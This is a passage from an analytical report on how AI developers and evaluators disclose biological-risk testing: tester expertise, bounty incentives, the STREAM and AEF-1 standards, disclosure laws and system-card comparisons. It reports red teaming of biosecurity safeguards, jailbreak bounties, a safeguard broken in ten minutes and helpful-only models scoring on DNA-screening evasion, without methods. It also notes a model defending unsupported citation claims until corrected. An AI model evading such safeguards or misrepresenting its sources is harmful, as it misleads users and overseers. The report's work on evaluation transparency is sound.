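Experience can partly replace time. In the search formula, only the product of the search rate r and the hours T matters, so an expert who finds things three times as fast needs a third of the hours. But only experience in the relevant field counts, and SecureBio's total of 36 years doesn't show how much was relevant to any one topic. The total could also mean three people with 12 years each, or one veteran and two people a few years past their doctorates.

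The right kind of tester depends on who the model might help. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, and its CB-2 threshold concerns well-funded teams that lack a world-leading specialist.

For CB-1, testers need to watch novices use the model. An expert reading instructions may fill in a missing step without noticing, while a beginner would get stuck there. Beginners may also do better than experts expect. In UK AISI's tests, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable virology protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. But novices can't judge their own results, so UK AISI scored the protocols on a ten-point scale and checked some in a laboratory.

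For CB-2, the hard part is recognizing what is new and correct. In SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5, one expert gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and it proposed experiments that closely matched an unpublished study the expert knew of. Someone who didn't know of the study could have seen that the proposal was sensible, but not that it matched what specialists had done.

The experts' knowledge also helped them catch the model's errors. The model sometimes made claims that the papers it cited did not support, and in at least one case kept defending its mistake until the tester pointed it out. A tester who didn't know the paper might have rated the answer highly. A lack of expertise among testers can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

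Biologists may still get poor results if they don't know how to work with language models. OpenAI gave helpful-only models and prototypes of its safeguards to a UK AISI team that it describes as combining biosecurity knowledge with skill in attacking AI systems. That team was looking for ways past the safeguards, which was not the main aim of SecureBio's three experts. SecureBio details the experts' biological fields but doesn't mention any experience in drawing answers out of AI models. They may well have had some, since they had tested earlier models, but readers can't tell how much.

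A virologist may be excellent at growing viruses but know little about how past biological weapons programs worked or why some failed. Governments keep part of that history secret, but testers with security clearance can compare a model's answers with it. Anthropic has listed red teaming with CAISI, the US government's testing center, separately from its other expert red teaming, which suggests a different kind of test. Readers still need to know whether the testers had clearance and experience with biological weapons, because working for the government guarantees neither.

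One person seldom has all these skills. The tabletop exercise for Mythos 5.1 partly addressed this by pairing each biologist with a specialist in language models. A list of a team's qualifications is most useful when it shows who worked together, because a biologist and an AI specialist working on separate tasks can miss what they would have found as a pair.

### What counts as an expert?

Reports often say that a model beat "experts", but the meaning of that claim depends on who the experts were and what they had to do. In the Virology Capabilities Test, a careful example, expert virologists scored only 22.1% on average.

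To make the test in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, SecureBio's researchers recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate research and an average of just under six. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on problems from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. The researchers then removed questions that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322.

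To get the human score, SecureBio gave each virologist questions in areas where they said they were skilled. This favored the humans, because the AI models had to answer every question. Even so, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of the virologists on their own question sets.

The virologists scored 22.1% in the test's harder format, where a nearly perfect answer earns nothing, so the score does not mean that they fail at four-fifths of their work. The answer key also represents what a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individuals were worse than expected at identifying that consensus. In a real laboratory, they would ask colleagues. The post's author remembers getting advice from several people during a PhD, some of them students. Such advice can help a great deal. On OpenAI's test of hands-on knowledge, the experts' consensus scored 17 points higher than a strong individual.

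A model that scores above 22.1% has therefore outscored a virologist working alone on a difficult test. That is impressive, and worrying if the user is a novice with nobody to ask, but it is much weaker evidence that a model can replace an experienced team. SecureBio also found a few cases in which AI models consistently gave answers that differed from the answer key, so some answers marked wrong may have been right.

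Other expert scores are very different. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports expert scores of 60% on a test of the theory behind hazardous weapons and 79% on ProtocolQA, a test of fixing laboratory protocols. The questions and formats differed, so these scores don't show that one group of experts knew more than another. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI made ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions open-ended for its o3 report, to make them harder and more realistic, so an expert score from the original format would have been a poor comparison.

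UK AISI defines experts more loosely, as people with PhDs "or equivalent professionals", and gives four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Its biology experts averaged 38% on more than 280 open-ended questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher. Someone with a policy background might know a lot about threats but very little about laboratory techniques, which the test also covers. If many participants were like this, the baseline would be too low for judging practical skill, and the models' lead would look too large.

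A comparison with the "best expert" can be even less reliable. GPT-5.5 beat every expert but one on World Class Bio, SecureBio's test of rare knowledge, and that expert had answered only two questions. A high score on two well-chosen questions is weak evidence of how that person would have done on the other 94. SecureBio was right to mention the number, because readers might otherwise have thought that one specialist was clearly ahead of the model.

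### Who pays the testers?

Payment can affect how hard people look and how freely they report. In its public trial, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first with a universal jailbreak. It paid a total of $55,000 to four winners, one of them a two-person team. Testers who are paid only if they find something have a strong reason to look hard, so their failure is more informative than that of testers who are paid the same either way.

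Prizes do not guarantee persistence, though. Someone who thinks the chance of winning is small may give up after an evening, and participants in the earlier trial averaged only about 16 hours each over two months. Anthropic announced the public trial's prizes on its third day, and the successes came on the sixth and seventh. The money may have attracted better attackers or kept people working, or participants may simply have needed that long.

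Developers often choose who may compete in a bounty program. Anthropic's program for Claude Opus 4, which opened in May 2025, was invite-only, and people had to apply. Selection can keep out malicious or unskilled participants, but it can also exclude skilled critics. Developers should therefore disclose how they picked testers as well as how many there were.

Outside evaluators have a different incentive, because they depend on developers for access to the next model. METR worked on Opus 5.5 without pay, but it needed Anthropic's permission to test before release. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 doesn't include payment terms. In its later summary for GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio wrote that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but that SecureBio had kept control of its own methods. It also thanked OpenAI and said it looked forward to more such work, which is ordinary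 politeness but also a reminder that an evaluator who upsets a developer may lose access.

A paid or dependent evaluator can still be right. SecureBio published unwelcome results, including a high score for the helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol on evading DNA screening. Payment alone is a weaker guide to an evaluator's independence than who chose the methods, who could edit the text and whether the evaluator has ever published unwelcome results.

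### Should reports name the testers?

Anthropic published the names of the people who got past its filters. SecureBio did not name the three scientists who tested GPT-5.5. Its summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives only the fields of the staff who questioned the model and leaves the detailed methods to the full report.

Naming the testers would let readers check claims about their expertise by looking up what they have published on the topic. Readers could also check whether a tester has worked for the developer, and whether the same few people test every company's models. If those people share a blind spot, they could miss the same risk in five models, and a reader who counts the five null results as independent evidence will be too confident.

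The case against naming testers is stronger in biology than in most fields. A tester may know which dangerous questions a model answered well and where its safeguards failed. If that person's name is published, hostile groups know whom to pressure, deceive or recruit. Some government staff can't be identified, and others might refuse to take part if they would be named, which would leave less qualified testers. The people who beat Anthropic's filters had less to fear from being named, because they had shown skill at attacking AI systems and weren't known for having access to weapons secrets.

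Most readers would learn less from the testers' names than from a better description of the work. A report could list each tester anonymously, with their field, years of laboratory experience, experience with AI models, employer, financial ties, hours on each topic, and whether they had tested earlier models. SecureBio already publishes some of this for the testers as a group.

Even if the list of testers is anonymous, a determined reader might identify someone from a detailed profile. Few people combine neurovirology with certain other specialties, and fewer still work at a particular small nonprofit. Broader categories such as "virologist, 10 to 15 years" reduce that risk, but they also make it harder to tell whether the tester could have recognized a particular danger.

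## What do standards and laws require to be disclosed, and what may be kept back?

Developers face a similar trade-off over details of a test other than the testers' identities, and several groups have proposed rules for it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM specifically for chemical and biological tests, after consulting 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and nonprofits.

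STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's scores, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting all the minimum requirements, a full point for also meeting all or most of the additional ones, and otherwise nothing.

Only some of the criteria apply to any one test. Six cover how open-ended answers are graded, and two apply only if there is no human baseline, which leaves 20 for a multiple-choice test with a human baseline. Three of those concern elicitation, so a report that left out elicitation entirely could still score 17 out of 20, or 85%. McCaslin and colleagues guard against this by considering a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every criterion, but a reader who saw only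 the total score could easily be misled.

The three elicitation criteria work as follows:

| Subject | Half a point | Full point |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers had, whether any matched the released one, and whether each had full or reduced safeguards | Also an estimate of the difference in ability, if nobody tested the released version |
| Safeguards during testing | Which safeguards were on in each test, and whether the testers tried to get past them | Also how hard they tried, for example in hours, or why they didn't try, and how much refusals affected the results |
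| Methods | A list covering prompts, tools, scaffolds, any fine-tuning, and how the testers generated and chose answers | The same methods in detail, including the fine-tuning data, how the testers designed the prompts, and limits on time or text |

In an invented example of good reporting, a developer reports that its red team spent 240 hours over six weeks developing ways past the safeguards. It also reports that its safety team then spent 12 more hours on one test in which the model refused many questions. Readers can judge the effort from these figures without learning any of the methods.

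Another criterion covers how long the company's safety staff had to consider the results before release. The date of an outside tester's final report doesn't show this, because the developer may have received preliminary findings much earlier, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Leaving out details that an outsider has seen

Under STREAM, developers can omit sensitive details from a model report without losing points if they meet two conditions. The report must confirm that the developer shared those specific details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party must provide an attestation, a signed statement about them. STREAM identifies some details that are likely to need this treatment, including methods of defeating safeguards. Developers can withhold other details in the same way if they reasonably believe the public shouldn't see them.

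Sometimes only sensitive details could show that the elicitation was rigorous. In that case, the outside party should attest to the rigor, not just to having received a file. "We reviewed the company's biology tests" would be nearly worthless to a reader. A more useful attestation might say, "We read all 40 prompts and the full description of the fine-tuning data. The methods were at least as strong as our own, and we know of no obvious method that the company failed to try." The reader still has to decide whether to trust the outside party, but knows what it saw and concluded.

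### What STREAM does not measure

A STREAM score measures how well a developer described its tests, not how good the tests were. Suppose a developer tests its ordinary product with the filters on, asks each question once and provides no tools. It can earn all three elicitation points by describing this accurately and explaining why it didn't try to get past the filters. A null result from these tests would be weak evidence, though the description would let readers see why.

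STREAM also covers only benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to be useful for red teaming and uplift trials, but warn that meeting them would not be enough. The standard includes criteria for reporting the qualifications of people who grade answers or provide the human baseline, but none for people who question a model by hand. It would not require a developer to report details like the backgrounds of SecureBio's three biologists or their 22 hours of testing. This is a serious gap for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, where the verdict depends heavily on expert judgment.

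Only information in the model report counts. A developer gets no credit for details that an outside evaluator publishes separately, or for a human baseline described only in the paper that introduced the test. This can make a well-documented test look as if details were withheld, but it saves readers from assembling the evidence themselves. McCaslin and colleagues called the 2025 standard version 1 and said they expected to update it.

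They also cite Audit Cards, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues for recording the circumstances of an evaluation, such as limits on the testers' computing power or data and whether anyone independent reviewed the work.

### Standards for outside evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum, whose members test AI systems, has a standard for evaluators called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. METR (2025), whose staff contributed to both AEF-1 and STREAM, describes AEF-1 as covering independence, access and transparency. AEF-1 includes a checklist for evaluators. Two of its conditions are that the developer had no organizational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest.

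SecureBio helped write AEF-1 and has published its own principles for applying it. It promises to state which model configurations it tested, whether its access was sufficient, and how any shortfall probably affected its judgment of the risk. Explaining the effect of a shortfall helps readers more than a list of dates, because the evaluator knows best what it did not have time to try. SecureBio also promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding, but its report on GPT-5.5 did not include this disclosure.

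SecureBio withholds content that could help someone do harm. To identify it, SecureBio uses the set of prompts that models should refuse in its BioTIER test, consults outside experts, or does both. Developers can read a report before publication and mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result for making the model look bad. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

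That last statement is valuable because readers cannot tell from a redaction alone whether it hides a detail that may not affect the argument, such as the name of a virus, or a result that would change the argument completely, such as the one test in which the model succeeded.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was not about biology, shows how much readers can learn from a statement that evidence was withheld. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that the conclusions depend largely on METR's judgment of evidence they cannot see.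 Without that disclosure, the report would have seemed much better supported than it was.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes AEF-1 because its checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, and not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. In METR's Anthropic assessment, the answer to the employment question was "No", although one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The answer was literally correct, but it would mislead a reader who looked only at the checklist. The standard's broader condition on disclosing conflicts could still cover such a case. Scientific journals often ask about several past years (the previous 48 months at *PNAS*).

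In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called on developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The signatories want those evaluators to be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They also want developers to help evaluators be open, and this help matters because an evaluator often can't publish without the developer's consent.

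National AI institutes favor openness with exceptions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test and the kind of user it represents, such as a typical customer, a specialist or a malicious actor. According to a July 2026 summary by UK AISI, the Canadian institute supports "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain their methods but withhold hazardous datasets and details of jailbreaks. The 2026 best-practice guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes Canada and the UK, covers only automated evaluations. Like STREAM, it therefore leaves out much of the human testing on which judgments about biological risk depend.

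### What the law requires

None of these standards is binding. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws on the subject, but under them regulators get much more information about testing than the public does.

The most detailed duties are in the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model and reduce its risks. Signing is one way to show compliance with the Act. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

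Signatories must send the AI Office a model report by the time they put a model on the market, though they can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. The report must include the results of their evaluations, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access and resources that internal and external testers had. The random samples are especially useful because a developer choosing its own examples might pick reassuring ones.

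The public receives much less. Signatories publish a summary of the model report, with high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards, but only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the full process. This exemption saves work on minor updates, but the public may get no account of how the developer established that the model qualifies.

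California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model, these developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under the law, catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with creating or releasing a biological weapon, if that help could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

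SB 53 permits redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer can avoid this duty by leaving details, such as its testers' hours, out of the required summaries, because an omission from a summary is not a redaction and does not have to be explained.

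New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to keep records detailed enough for third parties to replicate their tests. Later amendments brought the law largely in line with California's approach, but it requires faster reporting of safety incidents and creates a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

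| Law | What the public gets | What goes only to regulators | What developers may withhold from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | High-level summary of risk results and safeguards, with exceptions | Full model report, with evaluation results, random samples, and testers' access and resources | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
| California, SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models; incident reports | Trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with a stated reason |
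| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Largely as in California | Incident reports, generally within 72 hours | Largely as in California |

None of the three expressly requires a developer to tell the public how many hours the testers worked, what qualifications they had or which tools the model could use. A system card could probably satisfy California's rule on outside evaluators with a short paragraph that names them and outlines what they did. SecureBio's reports and the Mythos 5.1 card both disclose much more than the law requires, but the extra detail is voluntary and a company could stop providing it.

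The laws can still make a voluntary statement more reliable. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million. A false claim that "four virologists spent 160 hours with a helpful-only version" would be easier to disprove than a vague one such as "we tested the model extensively".

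More duties may follow in the United States. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for independent assessment.

### Where the Frontier Model Forum and STREAM disagree

A process detail can do harm by helping someone repeat the testers' work, or by revealing that the work is worth repeating. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* deals with both dangers by sorting information according to who should see it:

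| Who may see it | What it includes |
|---|---|
| The public | Research question, scientific field, general methods, participants' backgrounds, models tested, sample tasks, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, in-depth methods, detailed analysis and elicitation methods |
| Only those who need it, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency | Specific model vulnerabilities, biology training data and private test sets |

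The list of details to be made public is fairly broad. It includes participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the AI model, which would have been useful to readers of SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5. It also includes one example question from each benchmark, with hazardous words removed.

STREAM and the Forum conflict over elicitation. STREAM gives full credit only if a developer publishes its elicitation methods in detail, including a description of the fine-tuning data. The Forum would share the methods only within trusted networks, and would withhold the specific data even there. It allows developers to publish general facts, such as the hours they spent or that the model had tools, but a developer who published only these might not earn even half a point on methods under STREAM.

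An attestation can satisfy both the Forum's tiers and STREAM. The Forum lets developers share restricted information with government agencies where appropriate, and STREAM accepts a government institute as the outside party. But the Forum's tiers don't require anyone to tell the public about the sharing. A developer could follow them by giving its methods to a trusted network and publishing nothing about it. Under STREAM, it would lose points for not disclosing this. STREAM's rule is better for readers and no more dangerous, since an attestation contains no methods.

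The Forum's caution is also broader than the hazard requires. Asking a model the same question several times, giving it web search and letting it reason for longer are familiar techniques that any competent user might try, so keeping them secret mainly withholds information from readers rather than attackers. The Forum's members also have commercial reasons to protect their methods. The case for secrecy is much stronger for prompts that defeat safeguards and for training data that makes a model better at hazardous work.

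### When a gap reveals the result

In the Forum's scheme, what a developer publishes can depend on the test results. The developer might name the field, such as virology, after a harmless result but keep it vague after a worrying one. It might also withhold the identity of an unreleased model if the results would significantly increase biological risk.

Withholding a detail because a result is dangerous makes sense for a single report, but readers who know a developer does this can infer something about the result from whether the detail is missing. Suppose a developer always withholds a certain detail after a dangerous result, and withholds it 20% of the time after a harmless one, for ordinary reasons such as trade secrecy. If a reader starts with a 30% probability of danger, the missing detail raises it to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. If the detail appears, the probability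 falls to zero.

Developers can avoid this by deciding before the test which details they will publish and keeping to that decision whatever the result, though they will sometimes withhold a harmless fact. They could make an exception for an unpatched vulnerability, which the Forum would release more widely after a fix or a set period, such as 12 months.

### Sorting process details by hazard

The plan for the NTI (2026) working group defines what a complete process statement would have to cover. An evaluation result describes how a particular system performed under a particular procedure. The system includes the model, its standing instructions, settings, scaffold, tools and safeguards, while the procedure includes the tasks, the evaluators' access and their resources. Some of these details are much safer to publish than others. The table lists them from least to most hazardous, with invented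 examples of wording that should be safe in most cases.

| Detail | Hazard | Safe wording |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Very low, unless they show how quickly someone broke a named product's safeguards | "Four people questioned the model for 160 hours, with at least 30 on each of five topics. They stopped after 40 hours without a new finding." |
| Credentials | Low for the public, higher for the testers | "Two virologists with 10 to 15 years in the laboratory worked beside two specialists in testing language models. None had worked for the developer in the past four years." |
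| Model version | Low, unless it identifies a weakness that people can still exploit | "We tested a helpful-only version of a checkpoint from two weeks before release. It scored within one point of the released model on harmless biology questions." |
| Tools | Low for general types, moderate for a specialized tool that made the difference | "The model could search the web, run code and use standard biology software." |
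| Prompts | Low for ordinary instructions, high for methods of defeating safeguards | "We compared 12 sets of instructions on separate practice questions and used the best. A government institute has read them all." |
| Fine-tuning data | High for the data, low for a general description | "We used 3,000 expert-graded answers on routine laboratory problems and stopped when scores on separate questions no longer rose." |

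Hours and credentials are at the top because they describe people's effort and can't be used to repeat it, so developers have little excuse for withholding them over misuse concerns. Time-to-success figures need more care. UK AISI reported that an expert broke one system's biological safeguards in 10 minutes. That is useful to policymakers, but publishing the method while the weakness remained would have been reckless.

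The model version is usually safe to disclose because an attacker can't learn how to use a checkpoint from its date or safeguards. A helpful-only model is dangerous if someone steals it, but disclosing that it exists adds little risk because OpenAI and Anthropic have already acknowledged using such models. The Forum recommends not drawing undue attention to an open-weight model's poor safeguards, but it accepts naming models that are already public because outside experts can then help reduce the risk.

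Fine-tuning data deserves the most protection. A good set of expert answers about hazardous work would be dangerous even without the model, and someone could use it to train an open-weight model. A general description of the data is much safer and still lets readers judge how thorough the training was. If even the type of data would point to a dangerous route, the developer can give the number of examples, the cost and the stopping rule, and have the outside party confirm that the data was relevant.

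Details that are safe on their own can be hazardous together. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report how scores change under different conditions, such as with and without a tool, so that readers can see what caused a result. But if a named tool raised the score on a hazardous task by 30 points, that comparison would also show an attacker which tool to try first. The developer could instead write that "the most useful of five added tools raised the score by 30 points" and name the tool only to the outside party. Readers would still learn that the model's ability depends heavily on its tools, which is a reason to doubt any null result from a test without tools.

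## What do published reports disclose, and have readers been able to use it?

Even the best-documented biology tests of spring 2025 left out about half of the information specified in the STREAM standard. Reed and colleagues, who had all helped write the standard, applied it to the system cards published between April and June for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

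### Three system cards from spring 2025

The researchers chose companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks and had published enough to be scored, so their results make the industry look better than it is. Meta, for example, said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and hacking abilities but did not share the results.

For most tests, two of the three researchers scored each criterion separately and wrote down their reasons. All three then discussed the scores and settled nearly every disagreement by consensus. Only one of them initially assessed the Gemini card. Each company's safety team could object to a summary of its scores before they became final.

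This is how each company did on the tests it documented best:

| System card | Best-documented test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench (general biology research tasks) | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | An early version of the Virology Capabilities Test, and a set of questions on knowledge related to weapons | 5 of 19 |

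These counts are generous because they include criteria for which a card met only the minimum requirements. Coverage also varied within a card. OpenAI at least partly met only 8 of 22 criteria for its long written questions about biological threats.

Reed and colleagues also built a composite card from the three cards' best treatment of each criterion. On the virology test, for instance, only Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores. The composite at least partly met 16 of 23 criteria and fully met eight. Every part of it had appeared in a published card, so at least one developer had found each part safe and practical to publish.

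Leaving out human scores can change how a result looks. In its model card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and roughly level with them on the other three. The comparison on the virology test is unfair to the humans, who had taken a harder version. Even so, the results look much more worrying with the expert scores than they did in the model card. Those scores were already public, so fear of misuse cannot explain why Google DeepMind left them out.

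No card met the other seven criteria on any test. None included an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have led to a different verdict. The missing account of elicitation matters most for estimating a test's sensitivity, since readers need to know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. Without knowing which results would have changed the verdict, readers cannot tell whether a model was far below the danger level or just under it. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a verdict.

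One of Anthropic's private tests for Opus 4 had 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps involved in making them. Without an example question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan. These are very different abilities, so the score was hard to interpret. With so few questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing one question with the dangerous words removed, as OpenAI did in its 2024 study of GPT-4.

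The scoring has limits. STREAM did not exist when the three cards came out, so the companies weren't trying to meet it. The scoring also left out red teaming and experiments with human participants, though the cards described some of both. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, but three cards from one season can't show a trend.

### Did the results support the verdicts?

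Even a complete description of a test may not explain why the developer drew its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes AI Lab Watch, examined the same three companies' reports in 2025 and argued that the results mostly did not support the companies' conclusions. His main complaint was that the companies published high scores and then declared the models safe without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

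On one of OpenAI's four biology tests, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was reaching saturation, the point where it can no longer separate strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help but had not reached that threshold. It did not say what kept them below the threshold, or what score would have put them over it.

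Google DeepMind's reason for its verdict was that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help a user through the key bottlenecks. The company mentioned red teaming but gave results only for the six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. The expert scores that Reed and colleagues added make it hard to defend the view that the model was weaker, at least for the skills in those tests. If the verdict was sound, it must be because answering questions is different from making a weapon, but the company did not make that argument in the card.

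Anthropic treated Opus 4 as possibly dangerous but not the smaller Sonnet 4, and repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable. Stein-Perlman replied that a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. He also complained that Anthropic mostly didn't explain what its thresholds meant or which tests its conclusion depended on. He called two of the thresholds absurd, including the one for the 33-question weapons test.

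Stein-Perlman's second argument was that companies were under-eliciting their models, and that outsiders could not tell by how much. The scoring by Reed and colleagues supports the claim about outsiders, since no card described elicitation fully. The size of the problem is less certain. Stein-Perlman believed that reported abilities were substantially, and sometimes massively, below the real ones. But he acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples because public information did not allow a systematic analysis, and they came from hacking and AI research, not biology. The cards contain too little detail to show how well or badly companies usually elicited their models' abilities in biology.

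Companies have a reasonable defense of some of this vagueness. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together, because nobody yet knows exactly how a test score translates into danger. A fixed rule might force a developer to call a model dangerous because of one flawed test, or safe because of another. They suggest that developers publish in advance an indicative list of results that would raise their estimate of the risk, while remaining free to revise the list. Stein-Perlman thought it should be easy for a company to explain its results and what would change its mind. He expected better elicitation and real accountability to be harder.

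### What changed by late 2026

OpenAI has since done part of what these critics asked. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, has separate sections for the tests used to assess "High" biological capability, those used for "Critical", the level above it, and those that are only informative, so readers can now tell which tests bear on which verdict. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, also gives numerical thresholds for several tests and explains how the company chose them. A year earlier, when METR asked for clear criteria for gpt-oss, OpenAI had said only that it had thresholds internally.

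The table compares four of the fuller recent disclosures with the August 2025 disclosure for gpt-oss. The last two rows cover open-weight models.

| Model and date | Version tested | Elicitation | Testers | Time | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Earlier helpful-only version for most human testing; final version for automated CB-2 tests | Web search and research tools | Internal and external panels; several named organizations | 16 hours for the tabletop exercise; no hours beside the red-teaming results | Above 0.80 is notable on two virology tasks, which bear on CB-1 |
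| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Pre-release and helpful-only versions | Filters off for SecureBio's capability tests | OpenAI and SecureBio | No dates or hours beside SecureBio's results | Numerical, with the source of each |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Helpful-only for an expert exercise; several safeguard settings for SecureBio | Minimal prompts in the expert exercise | Two pandemic scientists; SecureBio; Sequitur Research | SecureBio gives its access dates; OpenAI gives no hours beside the expert exercise | None yet for a laboratory automation test |
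| CWM (Meta), May 2026 | No malicious fine-tuning | Several standing instructions, best result reported | Meta | A 15-minute limit per attempt, for hacking tests | Comparison with other open-weight models |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Fine-tuned to stop refusing and to do better at biology | Web search, highest reasoning setting | OpenAI, with three outside reviewers of the method | An hour of questions for the reviewers | Set in advance but not published |

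Published reports are weakest on how much time testing took, although hours are among the safest details to publish. They have improved most on which versions of a model were tested since Bowen and colleagues complained in 2025 that companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards.

For Claude Opus 5.5, readers have to begin with the Mythos 5.1 row, because Anthropic's "no" on CB-2 rests largely on a comparison with that model. Anthropic had some uncertainty about its verdict on Mythos 5.1, which makes the verdict on Opus 5.5 uncertain too. The comparison also has the weakness that Stein-Perlman found in the case for Sonnet 4, since similarity to a model below the threshold is reassuring only if that model was well below it. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many general tests, so readers need to know whether the biology tests were hard enough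 to show a similar gain.

Anthropic has also moved away from thresholds that are decisive on their own. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models alongside the system cards for new ones. This may lead to better decisions, since no single biology test should determine the verdict. But the lack of a statement of what would change the verdict now matters more, because readers can no longer infer it from a pass mark.

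#### A threshold that readers can examine

A published threshold lets readers see how a model's score compares with it, as in one of OpenAI's newer tests for Critical capability. The model has to predict how a virus that infects bacteria will mutate in a laboratory experiment. A lower score is better because it means the model gave more probability to what actually happened. OpenAI set the threshold at 9.40, using a simple statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said that choosing a number had been difficult. GPT-6 Astra scored 13.13 and a helpful-only version scored 12.58, so neither reached the threshold.

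A reader can see that both versions missed the threshold and that the helpful-only version came closer. If the score uses natural logarithms, as such scores usually do, that version's gap of 3.18 from the threshold means it typically gave the true outcome about one twenty-fourth of the probability that a model at the threshold would. Outside biologists can also dispute the threshold itself, for example by arguing that a worse score would already be useful to an attacker, whereas the o3 card gave them nothing comparable to dispute.

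The same card includes results that point the other way. SecureBio found that the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of published performance when rebuilding biological AI tools from scientific papers, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This version also produced the first answer to earn full credit on both criteria of SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. SecureBio's experts questioned how efficient and reliable that answer would be, so its practical value is uncertain. OpenAI also notes that SecureBio's scores on knowledge questions came from the ordinary pre-release version and exclude refused questions, so readers can tell that they are not helpful-only results.

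#### An expert exercise with withheld findings

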